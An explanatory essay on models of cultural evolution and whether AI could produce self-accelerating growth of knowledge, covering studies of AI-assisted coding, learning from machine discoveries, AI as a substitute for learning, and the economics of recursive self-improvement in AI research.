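θ measures how much the output depends on the amount of code at the start. σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more code can make up for less work later on. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3 and means that the two are poor substitutes. They hold later work fixed, so R is 1, but varying both factors shows which one is scarce. In this example, θ is 0.5.

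| Increase in code | Increase in later work | Increase in output |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | none | 1.21× |
| 10× | none | 1.26× |
| Unlimited | none | 1.26× |
| 10× | 2× | 2.51× |

In the model, once code has increased tenfold, even unlimited further code adds almost nothing to output, but doubling the later work doubles it. The model's limit on output would disappear if AI systems could do the later work without human review.

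The measurements fit this explanation but do not prove it. AI tools may write more lines than a person would for the same feature. If so, the figure of 17.3 exaggerates the amount of potential software that developers failed to release. Releases also differ in size and quality.

Demirer and colleagues then looked at four software marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps had risen in most of them since mid-2025, but the total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of them. A growing share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. This resembles Lewis and Laland's culture of many variants and little added usefulness. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the additional apps are poor, which would mean that developers failed to select, or whether users have not yet had time to find and choose the good ones.

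### Cheap tests and expensive experiments

Whether invention is scarce depends largely on what a test costs. Let *g* be the cost of generating a proposal, *t* the cost of testing it and *p* the share of proposals that turn out to be good. The average cost of a confirmed discovery is then

(g + t) / p

In two hypothetical fields, each proposal costs $1. In the first, a computer runs each test for one cent, and one proposal in 1,000 is good. In the second, each test is an experiment that costs $10,000, and one proposal in 100 is good.

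| | Computer test | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a discovery | $1,010 | $1,000,100 |
| If proposals become ten times cheaper | $110 | $1,000,010 |
| If twice as many proposals are good | $505 | $500,050 |

Cheaper proposals make discoveries much cheaper in the first field but save only $90 per discovery in the second. The second field needs cheaper experiments or a better choice of what to test. AI could still contribute a great deal to that field, because knowing how things relate to each other raises the share of good proposals, as it did in Yaman and colleagues' study. In AI research itself, the experiment is often a training run, so computing power may be the main cost.

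Easy testing does not guarantee many discoveries, however. Checking a proof of an Erdős conjecture in Lean takes much less work than finding one, and GPT-6 Astra failed to solve most of the conjectures it tried. For problems this hard, *p* may be close to zero, and good ideas are still the scarce factor. For easier problems, mathematicians now have the difficulty of choosing which results deserve attention. OpenAI published 722 manuscripts at once, and a computer check that a theorem is true does not show whether it is worth knowing.

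Researchers can also reduce the resources a test requires. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, mention chemistry, where automated equipment can test many recipes quickly. This works when researchers know what result they want. Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, expect people and AI to do well together on problems with a defined goal, but see a long-term risk in relying heavily on current AI when the aim is to find new directions.

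### Can people keep what machines discover?

So far, AI systems have produced proposals and people have checked them. People can also learn from a machine and teach each other what they learned, so that humans and machines form one culture. Brinkmann and colleagues tested whether a discovery would survive in such a culture after the machines were removed.

The 1,155 participants played a game on a network of 12 nodes joined by links. Each player made ten moves, gaining or losing points on every link. Players who always took the highest immediate reward could earn at most 2,000 points. The best strategy was to accept three early losses of 50 points to reach links worth 400 each, for a total of up to 2,650. People tend to avoid losses, so the researchers expected few to find this strategy. A small neural network could discover it by trial and error in about five minutes.

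The 30 populations each had five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the eight first-generation players were machines, and all later players were human. New players saw the average scores of five members of the previous generation and chose one to learn from, without knowing whether it was a person or a machine. They watched that player's moves, repeated them and then tried for themselves. The networks kept changing, so memorising a route was useless.

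None of the 195 people in the first generation found the best strategy. In the all-human populations, only one person out of 600 found it, and four others learned it from that person. In all 15 mixed populations, at least one person learned it from the machines, and in 9 of them people still used it in the last generation. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the human learners in the mixed populations could describe the strategy in words, so they had understood it and were not just imitating moves.

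Some of the benefit may have faded. The mixed populations outscored the all-human ones by about 405 points in the generation that learned directly from the machines and by about 229 in the last generation, but these estimates are uncertain enough that the true decline could be small. The other 6 mixed populations lost the strategy altogether.

Brinkmann and colleagues used a simulation to identify when machines make a lasting difference. They gave machines a discovery rate 1,000 times that of people and varied how hard the best strategy was to find and to pass on. Lasting gains appeared only when people were unlikely to find the strategy themselves and it was moderately difficult to transmit. People don't need a machine to find an easy strategy, and one they can't learn is lost when the machine is gone.

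A simplified calculation shows why the difficulty of transmission matters. Suppose that all eight members of each generation try to learn a strategy from someone who knows it, and that the strategy survives if at least one succeeds. If each has a one in two chance of success, the strategy survives four handovers in 98 per cent of cases. If each has a one in ten chance, it survives in about 11 per cent.

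The choice of whom to learn from also mattered. In the simulation, adding machines helped only when learners picked the best performer of the previous generation. When they learned from someone at random, the machines' discovery did not become established. In the experiment, 90 per cent of the first learners in the mixed populations chose to learn from a machine. They had a reliable score to go by, which people often lack when they compare scientific theories or ways of running a company.

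Brinkmann and colleagues had to design the task carefully to get this result. In pilot experiments, people solved simpler versions without help, and they could not learn or pass on strategies that required long, precise sequences of moves. The experiment therefore shows that discoveries between these two extremes exist, but not how common they are outside the laboratory. Go and chess provide some examples, since players have improved by studying AI systems. By contrast, biologists use AlphaFold's predictions of protein shapes, but according to Brinkmann and colleagues it has not yet given people new intuitions about how proteins fold.

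A discovery that people cannot learn is still useful as long as the machine exists, and exact copying can preserve the machine indefinitely. But people would depend on the machine for that knowledge and would have to judge its answers by testing the results instead of following the reasoning.

### When AI replaces learning

People learned something new from the machines in Brinkmann and colleagues' experiment, but people can also use AI to avoid learning. Zhong and colleagues modelled the long-term effect on culture, distinguishing AI as a complement from AI as a substitute. A writer uses AI as a complement by asking for suggestions but doing most of the writing, and as a substitute by asking for a finished essay.

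The analysis starts from Henrich's model and assumes that AI lowers both α, so the average learner falls less far short of the best teacher, and β, so people's results become more alike. AI used as a substitute lowers both by more than AI used as a complement. In the first comparison, a complement reduces α by 20 per cent and β by 5 per cent, while a substitute halves both.

The consequences follow from Henrich's formula if everybody uses AI in the same way and can learn from the best teacher. The example is the hard skill from the discussion of Tasmania, with α = 8 and β = 1.

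| Use of AI | Average learner compared with the teacher | Change per generation, 800 learners | 4,000 learners | 1,000,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −7.42 | −0.74 | +0.87 | +6.39 |
| Complement | −5.85 | +0.50 | +2.03 | +7.27 |
| Substitute | −3.71 | −0.37 | +0.44 | +3.20 |

Learners who use a substitute end up closest to their teacher, so in any one generation a substitute is the best choice for the average person. But culture advances through the few learners who surpass their teacher, and there are fewer of them when everyone produces similar work. With these values, a substitute halves the speed of change, which slows both the loss of a skill in a small population and its growth in a large one.

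In this example, a complement does better than no AI. With it, 800 learners improve a skill that they would otherwise gradually lose. The complement slows growth only when β(0.577 + ln N) is more than four times α, which can happen when a skill is easy and the population is large. With 4,000 learners and β at 1, it slows growth for skills with an α below about 2.2.

In the simulations by Zhong and colleagues, populations that used AI as a substitute were ahead at first, but those that used it as a complement overtook them after 18 generations. When people could choose freely and imitated whoever was doing better, everyone eventually used AI as a substitute. Complementary use won only when people belonged to separate groups and learned mostly within them, because groups that used AI this way then had time to pull ahead before substitution spread to them. In one set of runs, complementary use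 won only if about nine in ten interactions took place within a group.

The result depends heavily on how much AI reduces variety. If a substitute halved α but lowered β by only 5 per cent, the hard skill would improve by 4.43 per generation with 4,000 learners, five times as fast as without AI. Zhong and colleagues cite evidence that people who use language models produce more similar work, but most of it comes from single tasks rather than chains of learners. They also acknowledge that neither their model nor Henrich's original has strong empirical support, and that real people use several AI systems in different ways.

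AI in this model also never discovers anything. It affects only how well people learn from other people, so the model leaves out the benefit that Brinkmann and colleagues measured, in which a machine becomes the best teacher. The model also doesn't allow for AI speeding up the whole process, a possibility that Zhong and colleagues mention but did not simulate. If a substitute halves the progress made in each round of learning, people who complete more than two rounds in the time one used to take would still progress faster.

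## Do the models predict a second runaway regime?

AI systems could speed up the growth of knowledge without starting a second runaway regime. Suppose human knowledge doubles every 28 years. A one-time step up would double it within a few years, and then growth would return to its old pace. With faster steady growth, it would double every 14 years. In a second runaway regime, each doubling would take less time than the one before, perhaps 14 years, then 11, then 9. These three cases look much the same at first, so we can't tell from a few years of rapid progress which one is happening.

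Most cultural models with fixed rates produce a steady state or, at most, exponential growth. For growth to keep accelerating, culture usually has to change the rates themselves.

### Inventions that change the rates

Kolodny and colleagues simulated groups in which a few major inventions change the model's parameters. Some, such as a new farming technique, let the land feed more people, and each multiplies the population by a random number between 1.2 and 1.6. Others, such as writing, help the group keep what it knows, and each multiplies the loss parameter by a number between 0.5 and 0.9.

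The number of major inventions at the steady state rises with the square of the population, so one jump in population multiplies it by 1.4 to 2.6. One invention that reduces loss multiplies it by 1.1 to 2. The repertoire climbs to its new level and stays there until another such invention occurs. When these inventions happened to occur close together, the group never reached a plateau and its repertoire grew more smoothly, even with the same parameters. Kolodny and colleagues conclude that sudden bursts in the archaeological record need not reflect a change in the climate or the human brain.

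Whether the jumps speed up depends on one assumption. Kolodny and colleagues make inventions that raise the population rarer in larger groups, on the grounds that a large population probably already uses most of what its habitat offers. If each person makes a major invention with probability p per time step, and a share q/N of major inventions raises the population, the number of such inventions per step is

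pN × q/N = pq

N cancels out, so the jumps arrive at a constant rate. In one pair of simulations, p was 0.08 and q was 0.002, which gives one jump about every 6,250 steps. If each jump multiplies the population by 1.4, the population doubles about every 13,000 steps. Averaged over many jumps, this is steady exponential growth.

The outcome changes if these inventions don't become harder to find. In the right-hand column below, their share of major inventions stays at its initial value for a group of 80 people.

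| Jump in population | Average wait if the share falls as N grows | Average wait if the share stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6,250 steps | 6,250 steps |
| Second | 6,250 | 4,460 |
| Third | 6,250 | 3,190 |
| Tenth | 6,250 | 300 |

In the right-hand column, the waits add up to only about 22,000 steps, however many jumps there are. The population would become infinite by then, so something the model leaves out would have to stop the growth.

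Kolodny and colleagues chose their assumption for simplicity and say the real relationship may be more complicated. They also suggest that the jumps could become more frequent as populations grow and culture accumulates. The Lower Palaeolithic lasted about 3 million years, the Middle about 250,000 and the Upper about 40,000, which would fit such an acceleration.

Inventions that reduce loss, such as the exact copying of weights, can't cause a second runaway regime by themselves, because they don't speed up invention. Software that lets the same chips run twice as many instances is more like a farming technique, because it raises N. A second runaway regime therefore depends on whether such improvements get harder to find as the number of instances grows, and how quickly.

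### The feedback condition

A simple equation makes this precise. Let A be the amount of knowledge and N the number of minds working on it:

dA/dt = c × N^a × A^p

The constant c sets the overall speed. The exponent a describes how the rate of discovery changes with group size. It is 1 if twice as many minds make twice as many discoveries, and lower if they duplicate each other's work, as similar copies of one model tend to. The exponent p describes how existing knowledge affects new discoveries. It can be negative if the easy discoveries have already been made.

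If knowledge also determines how many minds there are, so that N grows as A^k, the equation becomes

dA/dt = c × A^(p + ak)

The growth rate of knowledge is then c × A^(p + ak − 1). It falls over time if p + ak is less than 1, stays constant if p + ak is 1, and rises if p + ak is more than 1. The following times assume that c is 0.05 and A starts at 1.

| Total exponent, p + ak | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten together |
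|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 periods | 23 | 33 | 375 | 1,240 |
| 1 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 139 |
| 1.25 | 13 | 11 | 9 | 2.7 | 66 |

The first doubling takes about the same time in all three cases, but the times differ greatly by the tenth. A tool that makes all research twice as fast doubles c, which halves every figure in the table without changing the pattern. This gives a one-time gain in speed, but the tool has to raise the total exponent above 1 for the acceleration to continue.

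With an exponent of 1.25, knowledge becomes infinite after 80 periods. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats such a result as a sign that the equation must break down before that point, though it may fit well until then. The paper also shows that growth can keep accelerating without becoming infinite in finite time, for example if dA/dt equals A × ln A. A growth rate that keeps rising would be enough for a second runaway regime.

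### Did population drive the human acceleration?

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer applied similar equations to human history. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, he found that populations and economies grew faster and faster over the last million years, with a growth rate roughly proportional to population size. This corresponds to a total exponent of 2, at which each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Larger populations had more ideas, which made it possible to feed still more people.

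The second half of this loop has weakened because people in richer societies tend to have fewer children. AI systems could restore it in another form, since better software and more chips allow more AI instances to run.

André and Baumard (2020), in *Cultural evolution by capital accumulation*, doubt that population matters so much. The people in their model divide a limited amount of time between learning what others know, discovering new things, and investments that are lost when they die, such as bodily growth. More inventors produce more inventions, but everyone then has more to learn, so the benefit of a larger population levels off. André and Baumard argue that this helps explain why the industrial revolution began in relatively small, rich countries instead of the most populous ones.

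They conclude that culture accelerates only if existing knowledge makes people better at producing more. In one version of the model it does, and growth speeds up at first, but the time needed for learning eventually stops it, as in Mesoudi's models.

Other versions of the model have two steady states. For instance, if people spend longer learning once their society knows enough, a population can stay at a low level of knowledge or, after passing a threshold, rise quickly to a much higher one. Growth would accelerate during that rise and then level off. The time needed to learn limits AI instances less than people, but accelerating growth would still not be enough to show that a runaway regime had begun.

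### Sudden growth from combination alone

Growth can also accelerate without more minds or better tools for thinking. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, studied a model in which new items come from combining old ones. Any set of i items produces a new item at a rate of α^i per period, so larger sets are less likely to be useful. With n items, the total rate is

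(1 + α)^n − 1

Their main example starts with 10 items and sets α to 0.01. The table adds a loss of 1 per cent of items per period, which they used in a second set of runs.

| Number of items | New items per period | Items lost per period |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 1 |
| 500 | 144 | 5 |

If no items are lost, the number of items becomes infinite after 242 periods on average. It takes about 195 of these periods to reach 100 items, so growth is slow for most of the time and then very fast. Steel and colleagues think this resembles the history of technology, from a dozen stone tools to billions of products, although they compare only the shapes of the curves.

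With loss, 7 of 10 runs exploded and 3 lost everything. Steel and colleagues prove that the process always ends in one of these two ways. Loss is therefore most dangerous early, when it nearly equals creation. If the loss rate were 0.8 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the chance of extinction would be at most about 11 per cent by their formula.

The explosion depends on how many combinations the group can test. With 500 items, there are more than 10^150 possible sets, far more than any number of people or machines could examine. Steel and colleagues limited their simulations to sets of up to four items, which delayed the explosion only slightly. Even with that limit, 500 items form about 2.6 billion sets of four. If a group can run only a fixed number of tests per period, the number of new items per period cannot rise without limit. The model therefore shows that the number of possible combinations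 can explode, but not that a culture can make use of them.

### New problems as well as new solutions

Most models treat every gain in the number of traits as progress. In *Modelling the emergence of open-ended cultural evolution*, Winters and Charbonneau (2026) object that this builds in endless growth, because culture then expands whenever it gains traits faster than it loses them. In their own model, knowledge is useful only if it fits a society's problems and goals, which also change.

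The model represents a society's culture by one string of 0s and 1s and its problems by another. Let E be how closely the two strings match, from 0 to 1. The society's resources in each time step are

S × E − C × (1 − E)

where S is the length of the string of problems and C the length of the string of culture. If both are 100 digits long and E is 0.8, the society has 60 units of resources. If E falls to 0.5, it has none. Each unit pays for one attempt to add, remove or change a digit in one of the strings. Depending on the settings, the society mostly adopts changes that improve the match or mostly adopts them regardless.

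About 98 per cent of the runs ended because the society ran out of resources. When chance dominated, the culture and problem strings matched less and less. When selection on both strings was almost perfect, many societies got stuck at about 11 digits, because few changes could improve an already good match. Open-ended growth required strong selection on both strings and enough chance to keep disturbing the match. In the successful runs, longer strings brought more resources, which allowed more attempts, and growth accelerated.

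The 98 per cent is an average over all the settings tested, including many dominated by chance, so it doesn't estimate how often real societies fail. Winters and Charbonneau also assume that every addition to the string of problems raises possible resources by the same amount, and that a society always divides its efforts evenly between problems and solutions. But their basic point doesn't depend on these details. If a culture only gets better at solving a fixed list of problems, its gains are limited to what solving those problems can provide.

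### AI research as a feedback loop

AI research is the field in which AI systems could most directly raise the number and ability of other AI systems. Economists model it with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for innovation in general:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency. When it doubles, developers need half as much computing power to train a model of the same ability. L is the amount of research labour, and δ sets the speed of progress. λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work, and β is positive if ideas become harder to find.

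With a constant number of human researchers, the exponent of A is below 1 whenever β is positive, and progress slows down. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who concluded in 2025 from the history of software and AI that progress in algorithms does not sustain its own acceleration without additional feedback. A later model by Davidson and others, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes, adds such feedback by letting AI systems do the research. The amount of AI labour is then computing power multiplied by efficiency. If computing power stays fixed, L grows in proportion to A, and the total exponent is

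1 + λ − β

Growth therefore accelerates if λ/β, the return to research, is greater than 1. Dividing the past growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort gives an estimate of this ratio. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, which makes the return 1, the border between steady exponential growth and a second runaway regime.

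Other estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. If research effort triples each year, the return is about 0.8 when efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year and 2.1 when it grows tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues cite published estimates for both growth rates, though the lower one covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

### Is computing power a limit?

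The condition λ > β assumes that research needs only more AI labour, but researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its research computing power in 2024 for the final training of its models, and the rest for experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. If labour contributes a share s of research effort and the computing power for experiments stays fixed, the condition for acceleration becomes

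s × return to research > 1

One of the cited estimates puts researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If AI took over exactly the work those salaries pay for, the return would have to exceed 3, which is higher than any of the estimates above.

However, s can change. If experiments and labour can't replace each other, experiments become the bottleneck as AI labour grows, and s falls. If a thousand capable AI researchers can learn as much from fewer or smaller experiments, s rises towards 1. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried in 2025 to measure which is true by studying how companies responded to changes in relative prices, but their findings were inconclusive.

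Training may be a second bottleneck. Research by Hans Gundlach and others suggests that algorithms have improved mainly for models trained with a great deal of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme example in which a model's ability is

min(A, T) × T

where T is the computing power used for training. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles the model's ability, but raising A any further does nothing. They also offer a more optimistic explanation. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected computing power to keep growing, and they might find other kinds if it stopped.

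The world's supply of AI computing power is still growing, by a factor of about 3.3 a year, and better models bring in revenue and investment that pay for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a separate feedback loop, which could sustain an acceleration even if improved algorithms alone could not. They expect this loop to be slower, because chips and power stations take time to build, and growth may run into shortages of electricity or capital. Local political opposition is another obstacle, and led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

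An improvement can speed up later research only after developers have tested it, trained a model with it and put that model to work. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and argues that progress can't become infinite in finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero, a limit that isn't visible in continuous-time equations.

In the example with an exponent of 1.25, A becomes infinite after 80 periods in continuous time. If knowledge feeds back only once every 5 periods, A reaches about 465 by then. The growth rate still rises, so this would count as a second runaway regime, but a far slower one. Extra instances can shorten the feedback cycle only if they can do more of its steps in parallel.

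### How strong is the feedback now?

To find out whether AI progress already sustains its own acceleration, Cunningham and colleagues put published estimates into the condition

r × u × 6.5 > 1

where r is the return to research. The 6.5 comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. It means that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. The unknown is u, the proportional increase in research effort from one more point. With r at 1, u has to exceed 0.15, so each additional point would have to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive.

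Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity. If the whole gain came from those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback has not been strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. They also consider the fourfold gain very likely to be an overestimate.

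Feedback below the threshold still speeds up progress. This feedback multiplies the long-run growth rate of efficiency by 1/(1 − F), where F = r × u × 6.5 is the strength of the feedback, if the other inputs to research keep growing as before. The following figures use the same 16 points and an r of 1.

| Gain in productivity over 16 points | Gain per point | Strength of feedback, F | Effect on the growth rate |
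|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4× | 2 per cent | 0.14 | 1.2× |
| 2× | 4 per cent | 0.28 | 1.4× |
| 4× | 9 per cent | 0.56 | 2.3× |
| 12× | 16 per cent | 1.01 | keeps rising |

The first two rows cover the range technical workers reported in a 2026 survey. If the gains at AI companies are similar, current feedback produces a modest step up in the speed of progress. Even with the fourfold gain, progress would become a little more than twice as fast and then continue at a steady rate.

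The conclusion is sensitive to the return to research, however.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research, r | Gain per point needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 0.8 | 18 per cent |
| 3× | 1.0 | 15 per cent |
| 3.5× | 1.1 | 13 per cent |
| 10× | 2.1 | 7 per cent |

If efficiency really grows tenfold each year while research effort only triples, the 9 per cent would already be enough. But research effort may now be growing faster than that, which would lower r. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used by coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. In a note published by METR (2026), a research organisation that assesses AI systems, two of the paper's authors call the calibration a very loose first draft and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

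The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year, and the effect of each point is probably growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of decisions its models and human researchers made during AI research. Claude models released in 2025 made the better choice 50 per cent of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. Anthropic's engineers also merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though lines of code are a poor measure of research progress.

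Forecasts made before most of this evidence appeared were cautious. In August 2025, the typical expert in a METR study saw a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective computing power, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, would triple in speed by 2029. The typical superforecaster, someone with an unusually good forecasting record, put it at 8 per cent. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. Such a system would not necessarily start a second runaway regime, because even if it did all the research, its progress could keep slowing if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose quickly enough.

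### Acceleration in only some kinds of research

An acceleration could also be real but temporary. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to improve model training unevenly, with larger gains in the parts whose results a computer can easily test. If a process has two steps that each take half the computing power, and AI makes only one of them more efficient, the whole process can become at most twice as efficient. Progress would be fast at first, then stop until AI could improve the other step too. Similarly, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double that use.

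AI systems might also improve rapidly at optimising algorithms but not much at work that is harder to test. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than an acceleration across all fields. Mathematics and software could then advance very quickly while many other areas progressed slowly. The rapid progress could still spread to those areas, for instance if the systems discovered an algorithm that let models learn from far fewer examples.

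Outsiders can't measure most of the quantities needed to answer this question, because AI companies do not publish how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI models. The best evidence on bottlenecks would come from giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, but that would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper method: asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, with twice as much computing power, and with both.
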